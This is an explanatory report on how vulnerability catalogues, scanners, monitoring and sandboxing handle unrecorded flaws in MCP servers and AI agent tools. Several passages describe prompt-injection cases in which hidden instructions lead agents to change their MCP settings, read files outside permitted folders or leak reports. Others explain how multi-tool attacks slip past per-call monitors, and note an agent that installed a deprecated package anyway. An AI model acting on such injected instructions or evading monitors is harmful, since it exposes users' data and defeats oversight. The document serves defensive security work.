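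IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* describes another incomplete fix in Langflow, besides the one to its login. This one concerned how the framework protected each project's MCP tools. If the owner had enabled MCP Composer and left the project's login setting at its default, Langflow treated callers without a login as the superuser. Trend Micro's researchers also found ways around two fixes in NVIDIA's robotics software. A scanner stops flagging software once the recommended version is installed, so it misses any flaw that the maker wrongly believed was fixed in that version.

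Even a correct record can arrive late. The advisory for MONAI Label came 71 days after the first attacks and had no CVE number for its first few days. For Langflow's July flaw, the entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a publication date of 17 July (*CVE-2026-9103*, 2026), 15 days after IBM's bulletin. A scanner that depended on INCIBE's entry would have missed the flaw until then, even though the details were on IBM's website.

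### More records than NIST can complete

INCIBE's entry lists the product as IBM Langflow OSS, but the Python package is named langflow. A scanner can't match the two names without data that links them. NIST's analysts provide that link when they add standard product statements to records in the NVD, but they no longer do this for every record.

The number of new CVE records rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to SC Media's *NIST overhauls National Vulnerability Database operations amidst record CVE growth*. By mid-November, the 2026 count was over twice the total for 2025, so analysts working at their 2025 pace would complete fewer than half of the year's new records. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there", Infosecurity Magazine reports.

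NIST's priority rules took effect on 15 April. The Hacker News (2026) lists several other changes:

- NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the authority that assigned the CVE number has supplied one.
- When somebody changes a record, analysts look at it again only if the change materially affects the data they added.
- Records that entered the database before 1 March 2026 and were still waiting for analysis now have the status "Not Scheduled", unless they are in the KEV catalogue.

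NIST says the changes will help it manage the volume while it modernises the database. Users can still ask for a particular record, and MeriTalk reports that NIST will process these requests as its resources allow. This helps owners who know that a record exists and lacks data, but those who rely on a scanner to find relevant records may not know what to ask for.

These limits are likely to affect small MCP servers more than well-known products, because NIST will usually prioritize a flaw in a small server only after attackers have exploited it.

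How much the missing detail matters depends on the scanner. One that relies only on the NVD's product statements can't match a record that lacks them. Others also read vendors' advisories or the version numbers in the original CVE record, which may be enough. Scanners that test a system over the network can't look for a flaw until somebody writes a test for it.

Patch Day Alert's *Two AWS bugs you'd never have heard about* argues that flaws in cloud companies' software kits are easy to miss in this system. It cites two flaws in the kit for SageMaker, an AWS service for building AI models. AWS announced them in February on its own bulletin page, and customers had to install the fix themselves. Neither was in the KEV catalogue, because attackers had not used them. The article warns that records of such flaws may lack a severity score, a flaw type and a product statement. But it quotes the NVD's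 scores and flaw types for both, so these two records were more complete than it suggests. Its advice to follow the makers' bulletins directly is still sound, especially for an owner who acts only on the KEV catalogue.

More NIST analysts would not have helped Langflow's users in July, because the analysts work from public material, which listed the wrong versions. They could not have completed a record for OpenCode either, because nobody had created one.

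### Which flaws qualify for a CVE number?

The CVE Program's rules don't exclude AI products, but in practice, whether a behaviour gets a CVE record depends heavily on whether the maker regards it as a flaw.

Prompt injection can qualify for a CVE number if it lets an attacker do damage through a particular product, as EchoLeak did in Microsoft's Copilot. But makers treat similar cases differently. Хакер's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026) reports that the security company OX Security found one type of prompt injection in Windsurf, Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. In each, a prompt could change the settings that determine which MCP servers the agent starts. By April, only the Windsurf flaw had a CVE number, because the other makers considered it a known issue.

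A company with all five products would therefore get an alert only for Windsurf. Someone comparing the products by CVE count might conclude that Windsurf was the least safe, when the records show only that its flaw received a CVE number.

OX Security traced a related problem to Anthropic's official software kits for MCP, which developers use to build their own products. To start a local MCP server, a program gives the kit a command. If the command doesn't start a server, the kit returns an error, but only after running the command. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes Anthropic's reply that this is not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change".

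Anthropic and OX Security both have reasonable arguments. A function for starting a program has to run the command it receives, which is harmless while only the computer's owner can write the command. It becomes dangerous when a product lets other people supply the command, as the open-source program GPT Researcher did through its web interface. Anthropic holds that the flaw is in GPT Researcher and needs a record under that product. OX Security replies that tens of thousands of developers will not all discover the danger, and that one change to the protocol would protect everyone who builds on it. User permission is also a weak safeguard when the approval request doesn't make clear what will change, as Wiz showed with several coding assistants.

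Anthropic's position means that each affected product needs its own CVE record before a scanner can match it. OX Security's research led to ten CVE numbers for products including LiteLLM, Flowise and Windsurf. A scanner can find those products, but it will miss a small project with the same mistake because that project has no record.

| Behaviour | Maker's position | CVE number |
|---|---|---|
| mcp-remote passes a server's login address to a command line | A flaw | CVE-2025-6514 |
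| OpenCode passes a server's login address to PowerShell | Outside its threat model | None by 22 October 2026 |
| A prompt changes Windsurf's MCP settings | Not reported | CVE-2026-30615 |
| A prompt changes the MCP settings of four other coding tools | A known issue | None by April 2026 |
| Anthropic's MCP kits run whatever command they receive | Expected behaviour | None for the kits, ten for products |

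Flaws in hosted services can get CVE numbers too. AWS assigned one to the CoreBreak flaw in its hosted agent service, but Patch Day Alert points to several older flaws in cloud services that never got one, including some that the makers had described as intended behaviour. A CVE number is less useful to a scanner here because the customer has no installed version to check and usually can't install the fix. Customers can still learn from it that something went wrong, then look for misuse in their logs or reduce an account's rights.

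The CVE Program has good reasons to give makers the first say. They usually know which versions contain the faulty code and what the product is supposed to do, and a false record wastes the time of everyone whose scanner flags it. If the catalogue accepted every claim, it would fill up with reports like the many that OpenClaw's maintainers closed as invalid.

But a maker also benefits from a short list of flaws, and the rules limit its power to refuse a CVE number. Once a flaw is public, as this one was after Pillar published it on 19 October, a supervising body can have another authority assign it a number over the maker's objection. Somebody still has to pursue the request, and the finder may have little reason to do so after publishing the details and seeing the fix released. People still running the old version would gain the most, but they are the least likely to know that there is anything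 to request.

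## What do signatures and code-scanning rules catch, and what do they miss?

Signatures and code-scanning rules don't need a CVE record, so they can sometimes catch a flaw that CVE matching misses. A pattern for one known attack matches only that attack and close copies of it, but a rule for a class of flaw can match a case nobody has seen before.

Suppose an attacker exploits a path traversal flaw, and a security company stores the exact request in its filter. The filter will block that request everywhere, but not a different request to a different program. A broader rule could block any file name containing the characters that mean "go up one folder". It would stop some attacks on the file-reading server even if nobody had reported the server's flaw. Vendors often call both kinds of rule "signatures", and many zero-days are new cases of old mistakes, so the common claim that signatures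 miss zero-days is too strong.

| What the defence examines | Pattern for one known attack or flaw | Rule for a class |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | The request that exploits Log4Shell | A file name that leads out of its folder |
| Files | The fingerprint of a known malicious package | A script that unpacks hidden code and runs it |
| Activity on a computer | The series of steps that one known program takes | A web server that starts a command shell |
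| Source code | A copy of a function known to be faulty | An unchecked route from a tool's argument to a file operation |

Even a narrow pattern can find unrecorded flaws in source code, because developers copy each other's code. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, collected 64,611 MCP servers and found that 28.3% were duplicates. One template accounted for 537 nearly identical servers. If somebody found a flaw in that template, a pattern for the faulty code could find the copies, even if the CVE record named only the original.

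### What each defence observes when an agent misuses a tool

Suppose a hidden instruction leads an agent to request a file outside the reports folder. The tool call has the right format, comes from an agent the company installed, runs under the employee's account and goes to a server the agent uses all day. The only thing wrong is that the employee asked for something else, and most security products have no record of what the employee asked for.

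*MCPSecBench* (2025) explains that MCP messages travel either over HTTP, the protocol of the web, or over standard input and output, which local connections commonly use to pass text between two programs. A network filter can't inspect messages sent over standard input and output because they never cross the network. With HTTP, a company can put a web application firewall in front of the server to check each call's arguments. Kumar and colleagues mention MCP Guardian, which combines such a firewall with login checks, request limits and logs.

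A firewall rule that blocks "go up one folder" would work there, but an attacker can often give the file's full path instead, which contains no unusual characters. ToFu's hostile inputs include such paths. If the agent's job is programming, the firewall also can't block everything that resembles code or a shell command.

File patterns work best on malicious packages that somebody has already reported. An attack through a flawed tool may not involve a malicious file, because the harmful part can be a few words in a tool call. A new malicious package can also look ordinary. Cisco mentions a real tool that helped users send emails and secretly copied each one to an outsider. Copying someone into an email is a normal feature, so a malware pattern would have little to match until somebody reported that package.

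Endpoint monitoring records which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact. This is better evidence, but an agent's normal work can resemble an attack. A rule that flags web servers starting command shells is useful on a machine where that never normally happens, but a coding agent may start shells all day. Bytebot's file-writing tool saved files by running a shell command as root, so a root shell alone would not distinguish an attack from normal use. The rule would have to examine the command or what it did next.

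An attacker can also split an attack across several tools. In an example from *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a weather tool returns malicious text and a file-writing tool then saves it to disk. Each tool does its normal job, so a monitor that examines one call at a time finds nothing abnormal to flag.

Code-scanning rules avoid this problem because they look for the flaw rather than the misuse. The 106 zero-days that VIPER-MCP confirmed all began as alerts from rules for classes of flaw, which is strong evidence that rules can find unrecorded flaws. But the rules also miss flaws in the classes they cover. On a server called mcp-media-processor, Ananto and colleagues found a path traversal by running the tool, while CodeQL and VIPER-MCP's taint queries raised no alerts. A rule can fail this way if the code opens files through a function that isn't on the rule's list, or if the analysis loses track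 of the input before it reaches the function.

Running the tool also misses some problems. About a fifth of the servers that only static analysis flagged had problems that produce no event ToFu can observe, such as settings that let too many websites contact the server through a visitor's browser.

### Which defences would notice two invented flaws?

The table compares the path traversal in the file-reading server with the missing ownership check in the document server's delete tool, assuming nobody has reported either flaw.

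| Defence | When it can help | Path traversal in the reading tool | Missing check in the delete tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue matching | Before an attack | No alert | No alert |
| Code-scanning rule | Before an attack | Probably an alert from a general rule | An alert only if somebody wrote a rule about ownership |
| Scanner that reads tool descriptions | Before an attack | Probably no alert, because the description is harmless | Perhaps an alert because the tool deletes files, with or without the flaw |
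| Web filter | During an attack | An alert if the file name looks suspicious | No alert, because the call contains an ordinary file number |
| File patterns | During or after an attack | No alert unless the attacker also brings in known malware | The same |
| Endpoint monitoring | During or after an attack | An alert if a rule protects the file that the attacker reads | Probably no alert for one deletion, but perhaps for hundreds |
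| The server's own log | After an attack | Evidence, if the server records file names | Evidence, if the server records who deleted whose file |

The path traversal involves an odd file name or a file in the wrong place, and a general rule can describe either. Misuse of the delete tool looks like normal use, because a logged-in user is deleting an existing file with a tool built for deleting files. A defence can recognise this attack only if it includes the rule that users may delete only files they own.

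Real agent tools have flaws of this second type. AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) reports that a plugin and an MCP server for AWS's security-review agent did not check who owned a storage bucket (a container for files in AWS's cloud). The plugin's flaw might have let an attacker get a project's private source code and any credentials in it. Now that AWS has described the mistake, a code-scanning rule could look for other programs that use a bucket without checking its owner.

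CraftedSignal, a threat feed, lists a flaw in another AWS MCP server that would be harder to catch this way. The server was supposed to apply a security policy to each request, but if the policy data failed to load at startup, requests silently bypassed the policy. A rule that only required the code to contain the policy check would probably have missed the flaw.

### How an MCP scanner works

An MCP scanner is a security tool for MCP servers. Unlike most code scanners, it examines tool descriptions, because the model reads them and may follow instructions in them. Cisco's open-source scanner combines several methods. It can also find servers through the settings files of well-known agents, which helps when a server is missing from the company's inventory.

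1. **File-pattern rules.** YARA is a language that malware researchers use to describe suspicious text or bytes. Cisco's *Advanced Features* explains that its YARA rules for MCP match tool descriptions and server configuration text. A rule could flag a description that tells the model to hide something from the user, for example.
2. **A model that judges descriptions.** A language model reads each description and decides whether it looks malicious. According to Cisco's *MCP Scanner*, users can also have Cisco's AI Defense service inspect the tools.
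3. **A comparison of code with documentation.** If the source code is available, the scanner traces each argument through the code, including helper functions in other files. A model then compares what the code does with what the documentation claims.

Cisco gives the example of a tool described as validating email addresses that actually sends the user's whole address book to an outside server. An ordinary rule could flag the network connection but couldn't determine whether the connection was justified.

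The first two methods would find nothing in the file-reading server's description. Sun and colleagues make the same point about bytebot, whose command injection flaw does not show in the tool's description. The code comparison could find the path traversal if the documentation limits the tool to one folder and the model notices that the code does not. If the documentation only mentions "reading files", there is no mismatch.

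When Ananto and colleagues ran all three methods on their 273 servers, the YARA rules accounted for 29 of the 46 servers flagged. The rules matched words describing what a tool can do, such as run a PowerShell script or send a Gmail message, rather than evidence that the tool failed to check its inputs.

Other pattern-based scans have the same problem. Cankurt's *MCP Server Security Audit 2026* tested 33 local servers and got 27 pattern matches, of which six were genuine concerns. The scan flagged eight of the matches as prompt injection, but all eight came from ordinary instructions telling the model to call one function before another.

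Cisco's documentation presents the scanner mainly as a way to detect malicious tools. A scanner that is good at finding malicious tools may be poor at finding flaws, because an honest developer can write a vulnerable tool and describe it accurately. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* presents Connor, another detector of malicious servers, which looks for behaviour that departs from a tool's stated function. Its F1 score, which combines the accuracy of its alerts with the share of malicious cases it found, was 94.6% on a dataset its developers assembled. Connor also found two malicious servers in real-world use. Neither result shows how well it would find an accidental path traversal vulnerability.

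### How much do MCP scanners disagree?

Chen and colleagues ran eight scanners on 37,288 MCP servers that they could start and interact with. Almost all the servers (96.89%) were flagged by at least one scanner, but none were flagged by all eight.

To check the alerts, Chen and colleagues sampled 100 flagged servers, and two reviewers examined the evidence and the code. The reviewers accepted an alert only if they could identify a concrete vulnerable behaviour or an unsafe route that an attacker could reach. In a separate test for missed flaws, the team used 38 servers affected by ten flaws with CVE numbers. The table has nine rows because one scanner, A.I.G, has two modes.

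| Scanner | What it mainly uses | Servers flagged | Sampled alerts that were correct | Known vulnerable servers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPScan | Source code | 80.0% | 56 of 123 | 26 of 35 |
| A.I.G, dynamic | Probes of a running server | 61.0% | 13 of 125 | 2 of 34 |
| Agent-Scan | Tool descriptions | 45.9% | 22 of 78 | 16 of 32 |
| A.I.G, static | Source code | 43.3% | 49 of 86 | 16 of 34 |
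| mcp-armor | Fixed rules | 40.6% | 12 of 59 | 4 of 21 |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | Tool descriptions | 26.5% | 17 of 69 | 7 of 33 |
| nova-proximity | Fixed rules | 8.8% | 19 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| mcp-gateway | Fixed rules | 2.6% | 31 of 32 | 0 of 35 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | Probes of a running server | 0.5% | 57 of 77 | 0 of 26 |

On average, 46% of the sampled alerts were correct, and the scanners found 24% of the known vulnerable servers, but results varied widely between scanners. Almost every alert from mcp-gateway was correct, yet it found none of the 35 vulnerable servers it scanned. MCPScan found the most but also flagged four fifths of all servers. The totals in the last column differ because not every scanner could process every server.

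Chen and colleagues measured agreement between each pair of scanners by Jaccard similarity:

similarity = servers flagged by both ÷ servers flagged by at least one

If one scanner flags 60 servers, another flags 40, and 15 servers are on both lists, their similarity is 15 out of the 85 flagged in total, or about 18%. The average across all pairs of scanners was 15.66%, and it fell below 6% when the scanners also had to agree on the type of flaw.

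The scanners disagree partly because some raise alerts more readily than others. MCPSafetyScanner flagged so few servers that its similarity with MCPScan could hardly exceed 1%, even if MCPScan had flagged all of those servers too. MCPScan and A.I.G's dynamic mode agreed most, at 47.8%, but two scanners that flagged servers at random at the same rates would reach about 53%. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that they detected the same problems.

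The scanners make different mistakes because they use different evidence. Some treated an argument named "token" as a leaked credential, although it was only a placeholder for the user's input. Scanners that read only descriptions missed unsafe outside content that reached the model through an online-shopping server, because the server's description looked harmless. Scanners that probe a running server sometimes treated a failed attack as evidence of a flaw.

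The test's sample of ten recorded flaws is small, and Chen and colleagues used default settings and a single model, Qwen3, for every scanner that relied on one. In their analysis, Cisco's scanner used only tool descriptions and specifications, so its results don't measure the code comparison. MCPSafetyScanner's results also vary greatly between studies. It flagged 0.5% of servers in this test but 43% of the clean servers in Sun and colleagues' test.

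Adding a second model to check the first doesn't always solve the problem. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent using Google's Gemini reported 17,558 flaws in MCP servers. A second agent using the same model removed obvious mistakes but kept just over 15,000. An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined a random sample of 2,287 of those and kept only 438. This drop shows how much the verdict depends on the model, but Haiku may have rejected some real flaws.

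### What detection still catches when the entry point is new

An attacker who gets in through an unrecorded flaw may have tried other ways in first, and often has more to do once inside. The earlier attempts and the later steps can both leave traces that a defence can detect without a record of the flaw.

In the universities campaign, the agents guessed passwords at an average of roughly 80 attempts a minute for six hours. Help Net Security lists remote-login services, a VPN server and network storage among the systems they tried. A system that counts failed logins across all those services could detect the guessing without an attack signature. An attacker who can find zero-days may still try known attacks first, and the agents also tried Log4Shell, for which narrow signatures have existed for years.

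These attempts targeted systems other than the MONAI Label server, so its owner might have had no such warning. The attack on that server left other traces, but the new Python process that ran the planted code might not have looked suspicious, because MONAI Label's training feature normally starts one. A file written outside the upload folder, or an outgoing connection that gave somebody a root shell, would be much harder to explain as normal activity. The case shows what monitoring could have detected, but Amazon learned of the campaign from the attacker's exposed control panel, so there is no evidence here that any university's monitoring detected it.

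Attackers who stay in a system leave more traces. UA.News' *Amazon says AI agents found zero-day flaw in 11 minutes* summarises Palo Alto Networks' findings from other intrusions with Cairn, in which the agents created lasting administrator accounts, stole personal data and altered a voting document on industry standards. A rule can flag every new administrator account, however the intruder got in, but a malicious edit is harder to recognise because people with access edit documents all the time.

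Decoy systems are useful for a similar reason. They have no legitimate users, so any attempt to use one deserves attention. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* reports that Amazon's decoys recorded attempts to exploit a Citrix flaw, CVE-2025-5777, before its public disclosure.

An attack through an agent may leave none of these traces. If an attacker exploits the flaw in the file-reading server to get a confidential report, the server reads the file and returns it through the usual channel. The attacker doesn't need to guess a password, start a new process or create an account. If the agent is already allowed to send email, even the message used to send the report out may look normal.

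## Which defences work before a flaw is recorded?

The confidential report in the last example would have stayed private if the file-reading server had checked where each file name leads. A developer can add that check before anyone reports a flaw. An owner who can't change a tool's code can still limit what the tool can reach, watch what it does, or search it for flaws before an attacker does.

### In the tool: checks on every argument

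A tool has to treat every argument as untrusted, but as Ananto and colleagues point out, no single check suits them all.

For a file name, the tool works out the file's real location and compares it with the permitted folder. The repaired handler in the file-reading server could look like this:

```
read_report(name):
    path = real location of name, starting from the reports folder
    if path is not inside the reports folder: refuse
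    return the contents of path
```

The check finds the real location by following every symbolic link and every instruction to go up one folder, so disguising the name doesn't help an attacker. It has to compare whole folder names. If it compared only the first few letters, a request for a file in "reports-private" would pass, because that name begins with "reports".

For a web address, the tool looks up the IP address and rejects the request if it belongs to the internal network. It then connects to that same IP address, since a second lookup could return a different one, and repeats the check for every redirect. Google's database server did not restrict redirects, and one of the OpenClaw rewrites missed an alternative way of writing internal addresses. A tool that needs only a few websites can allow only those on a fixed list, which is simpler and safer.

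The best protection against command injection is to avoid the shell. Bytebot built a shell command to save a file, although programming languages have ordinary functions for that. A tool that needs another program can start it directly and pass the arguments as a list. Characters that a shell would read as the start of a new command then have no special meaning. The program may still read an argument that begins with a dash as an option, so the tool has to reject such arguments or mark where the options end.

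The missing ownership check in the invented document server is a different problem, because the argument is an ordinary file number. The developers could write one function that looks up a file and checks its owner, and make every handler use it to get files. A programmer who later adds a handler for renaming files can't forget the check. The user's identity has to come from the login, not from an argument, because the model writes the arguments.

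These checks take few lines of code, but somebody has to write them for every argument of every tool and put them in the right place. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, applied limits on resource use only after storing the attacker's data. Strict checks can also break legitimate uses. For example, the repaired handler would reject reports that a team keeps behind a symbolic link.

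Training the model to resist hidden instructions is no substitute for other defences. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) summarises an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, in which agents retrained on a larger collection of prompt injection attacks became easier to hijack in three of four tests. A large collection can contain the same attack thousands of times, so its size is a poor measure of how many kinds of attack it covers.

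### In the deployment: what one flaw yields

Most owners can't rewrite the tools they install, but they decide what an attacker finds after breaking into one. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a guide from the security consultancy Mandiant, Czarniak (2026) advises companies to assume that attackers will exploit some flaw. Czarniak cites Mandiant's estimate that exploitation now begins on average seven days before a patch exists.

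Suppose a company's agent answers customers' questions about their invoices. It looks up the invoices in a database, converts them to PDFs and replies by email. The PDF tool has a command injection flaw that nobody has recorded. An attacker who is also a customer sends an email with hidden instructions that make the agent pass a harmful value to the tool.

At first, the tool runs under an administrator's account on an office server. It has a permanent key to the whole customer database and can connect to anything. The table adds one limit at a time and keeps the earlier ones:

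| Limit added | What the attacker can no longer do | What the flaw still yields |
|---|---|---|
| None | | The server, all customer records and a route to other machines |
| The tool runs in a container, without administrator rights | Read or change the server's other files | The database key and the network |
| The key is read-only and covers only the customer who wrote | Read or change other customers' records with that key | The attacker's own invoices, and the network |
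| The key expires after ten minutes | Use a stolen key the next day | New keys, for as long as the attacker controls the tool |
| The container can connect only to the database | Attack other machines, or open a connection to the attacker's own | Data that leaves inside a PDF |
| Each email gets a new container | Leave code behind that collects the next customer's data | The attacker's own invoices |

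These limits aren't specific to command injection, so they would contain an unrecorded path traversal just as well. They depend on ordinary software outside the container to identify the customer from a login and issue the matching key. If the model chose the customer, a hidden instruction could make it choose a different one. The attacker could also put new instructions for the model into the PDF tool's output, so the email tool needs its own limit, such as replying only to the customer who wrote.

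Zenity's researchers reached other agents' code and users' conversations because AgentCore's default role had excessive rights, and the attackers' code on the MONAI Label server ran as root. These cases make the argument for narrow rights plausible, but they don't measure how many attacks narrow rights stop.

The main drawback of these limits is upkeep. Czarniak recommends giving an agent that edits code a short-lived token for one repository and one branch. Somebody has to build the system that issues these tokens and adjust it whenever the agent gets a new task. If the limits keep interrupting work, the owner may be tempted to widen them.

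Isolation can also fail, because the software that provides it has flaws. The list of findings published by Anthropic (2026) includes a flaw in runc, a program that starts containers, through which a container image could write to the host's files. It also includes a high-severity memory flaw in Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines.

### Before an agent installs or starts a tool

Limits on a running tool come too late if its package steals credentials at startup. Help Net Security reports that two releases of Microsoft's official Python package for building agents contained a credential stealer. A rule that allowed only packages from well-known publishers would have allowed both releases.

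Czarniak recommends that companies have their systems fetch packages from an internal store, where automated checks run first, and that they record a hash of each tool to detect silent updates. A company can also wait several days before accepting a new release, so that others have time to notice if it is malicious. Waiting also delays security fixes, as Corelight's frozen servers did, so someone has to let urgent fixes through.

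The check has to run outside the agent. In the session that Glow Labs described, the agent read a deprecation notice and installed the package anyway. A program that starts only approved servers would have stopped it regardless of the model's output. Such a program can't detect an unrecorded flaw in an approved server, and Czarniak notes that checks before installation don't cover what a tool does afterwards.

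### At run time: watching tool calls and processes

A monitor can record each tool call at a proxy between the agent and its tools, or watch which files, processes and addresses the tools use.

In the invoice example, the proxy might miss the harmful value in the PDF tool's argument. But that value makes the tool start a command shell, which it never does in normal work. A rule that forbids the tool from starting a shell can block the attack even if no one has recorded the flaw.

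Amazon advises letting high-confidence detections like this one trigger an automatic response while people oversee the outcomes, Help Net Security reports. For the invoice agent, the response could stop the container, cancel the database key and save the log. Czarniak wants fixed, tested procedures to carry out such steps, and would let AI help sort alerts and recommend policies but not act on them.

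If the alarm is false, one customer waits longer for an invoice. An automatic response that shuts down a shared database would do far more damage, and an attacker who learned what triggers it could cause the shutdown on purpose.

The shell rule shows why monitoring execution appeals to people worried about zero-days. The repaired file handler and the narrow database key also work before a flaw is recorded, and neither has to recognise an attack, so a vendor's sponsored article in Cybersecurity Dive is wrong to call monitoring "the only approach that holds up". The article contains no test results on how many attacks monitoring stops or how often it raises false alarms.

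False alarms matter because agents make so many calls. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. That is 100 false alarms a day, or nearly 17 hours of work if each takes ten minutes to check. If one real attack happens each week and triggers one alert, about one alert in 700 is real. Raising the alert threshold reduces the work, but the monitor then misses more attacks.

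The PDF tool is easy to monitor because it does one thing, but the rule against starting a shell would constantly interrupt a coding agent. Czarniak recommends fixed rules as the first layer and a separate model that evaluates requests as the second. Fixed rules give the same answer every time. The model can interpret requests that no rule anticipated, but it may make mistakes.

ToFu watched Python tools much as a run-time monitor would, so its results give some idea of how accurate such monitoring can be. The reviewers rejected about a fifth of its candidate bugs as not vulnerable. But ToFu sent hostile inputs on purpose, so this rate doesn't show how often a monitor would raise false alarms in normal use.

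Harm done through permitted actions, such as emailing out a confidential report, is even harder to detect. Czarniak recommends monitoring where data travels, a method known as toxic flow analysis, but calls the detailed version a "complex architectural challenge". In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value as the code copies it, but a language model may summarise or translate the report, so the email may contain none of the original words.

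A company could use a coarser rule that blocks all outside email once an agent has read a confidential file. That would stop the leak, but it would also block any legitimate outside email the agent tries to send afterward.

The same article claims that monitoring can show which recorded flaws matter, because it reveals which functions run. Activity does show that a function is reachable, but a function that has never run may be reachable too. For example, Google's Agent Development Kit had a flaw in the feature that replays test sessions. An owner who never replayed tests would have seen no activity in that code, yet an outsider could have called it.

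### In the code: searching before attackers do

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to look for unrecorded flaws, and they can fix the ones they find. They start with advantages because they have the source code, can create test accounts, and know what the software is supposed to do.

The largest public record of such a search comes from Anthropic, which uses its models to search open-source software for flaws and reports what they find to the maintainers. This work runs alongside Project Glasswing, the early-access programme for Mythos Preview that Anthropic began in April 2026.

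| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The rows don't form a simple sequence because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the outside review. Only 1,862 of the confirmed findings had therefore reached a maintainer. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the remaining confirmed findings.

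The 6,009 confirmed findings are 94.2% of those reviewed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Three of the totals fell in November, partly because Anthropic had found that many reported findings duplicated its own earlier ones.

About 12% of the reported flaws have a patch. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 reported flaws of high or critical severity, or 14%, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Both figures show that reports have been arriving much faster than patches, but comparing them doesn't reveal whether patching has slowed, because the later 12% figure includes less serious flaws.

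Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, counts even fewer fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports his analysis of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger. He found that 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. Of the remaining 5,276, Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, only 15 more than in September.

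Anthropic's own count of 629 patches is almost three times as high. Timing may explain part of the gap, because Anthropic doesn't name the affected project in the ledger until the finding's disclosure window has closed. By either count, maintainers haven't yet fixed most of the reported flaws.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without the details. For each finding in the ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the full description. When it later publishes the description, anybody can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the text. Until then, the hash doesn't show that the flaw is real.

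### What the reports cost maintainers

Stenberg's project, curl, asked to join OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source projects. On 5 November, the maintainers received 45 reported vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives their verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability, in every case of low severity | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
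| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the one report that was completely wrong, the suggested fix would have introduced the reported vulnerability. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, so Stenberg called their quality high, though he said they were labelled too eagerly. The curl project has also become stricter about what it counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

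The result is consistent with Anthropic's 94.2%. That rate comes from findings that outside firms reviewed, starting with the most serious, and a real flaw counts as valid even if the maintainer won't fix it. With OSS Scanner, the maintainers do that review.

Even a correct report takes work to handle. Stenberg complains that AI reports are always too long and says most of the fixes still needed human effort. When he wrote, 11 of the reported bugs were still open. He said somebody else would probably have found and reported the same problems, but that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this minor.

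The curl project has also received a more serious report. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the project had brought its October release forward by a few weeks to fix one significant flaw, and would fix 21 others in the same release. He didn't say there whether AI found them.

Organisations that search their own code have fixed flaws faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's product for companies, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to Techzine. A company that finds a flaw in its own code can assign an engineer to it the same day, while an outside finder has to wait for a maintainer who may be a volunteer.

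### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI has tried to supply the missing labour through Patch the Planet. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check the models' findings and write patches before contacting a maintainer. In the first week, they proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects, and maintainers merged 37. The maintainers of aiohttp wrote and merged eight fixes themselves within hours of a private report.

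By 25 October, Patch the Planet had 1,995 findings in 68 projects, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). The engineers had written patches for 679, and maintainers had accepted 466, or 23% of the findings. This share is higher than Anthropic's 12%, but not every finding is a vulnerability, and an accepted patch may not have reached users yet.

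Patches can also cause regressions, where something that used to work stops working or gets worse. Trail of Bits examined more than 130 merged changes and found 21 regressions. Most affected the software's functions, and none weakened a security protection. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished testing them. Those customers get protection sooner but risk regressions.

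Patch the Planet is part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider programme for defenders. Daybreak's Blue tier is for general defence, and its Red tier gives authorised researchers more capable models. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that one of these models found 948 potential issues in the Linux kernel. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. The subsidy pays for using the models, so maintainers still have to find time to act on the results.

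Trail of Bits says the hard work now comes after discovery. It recommends that maintainers document how their software should behave, which attackers it has to withstand and how they rate severity. One cryptography project's security documentation greatly reduced false findings. The maintainers of the invented document server could write "only the owner may delete a file", so that a model would not have to infer the rule.

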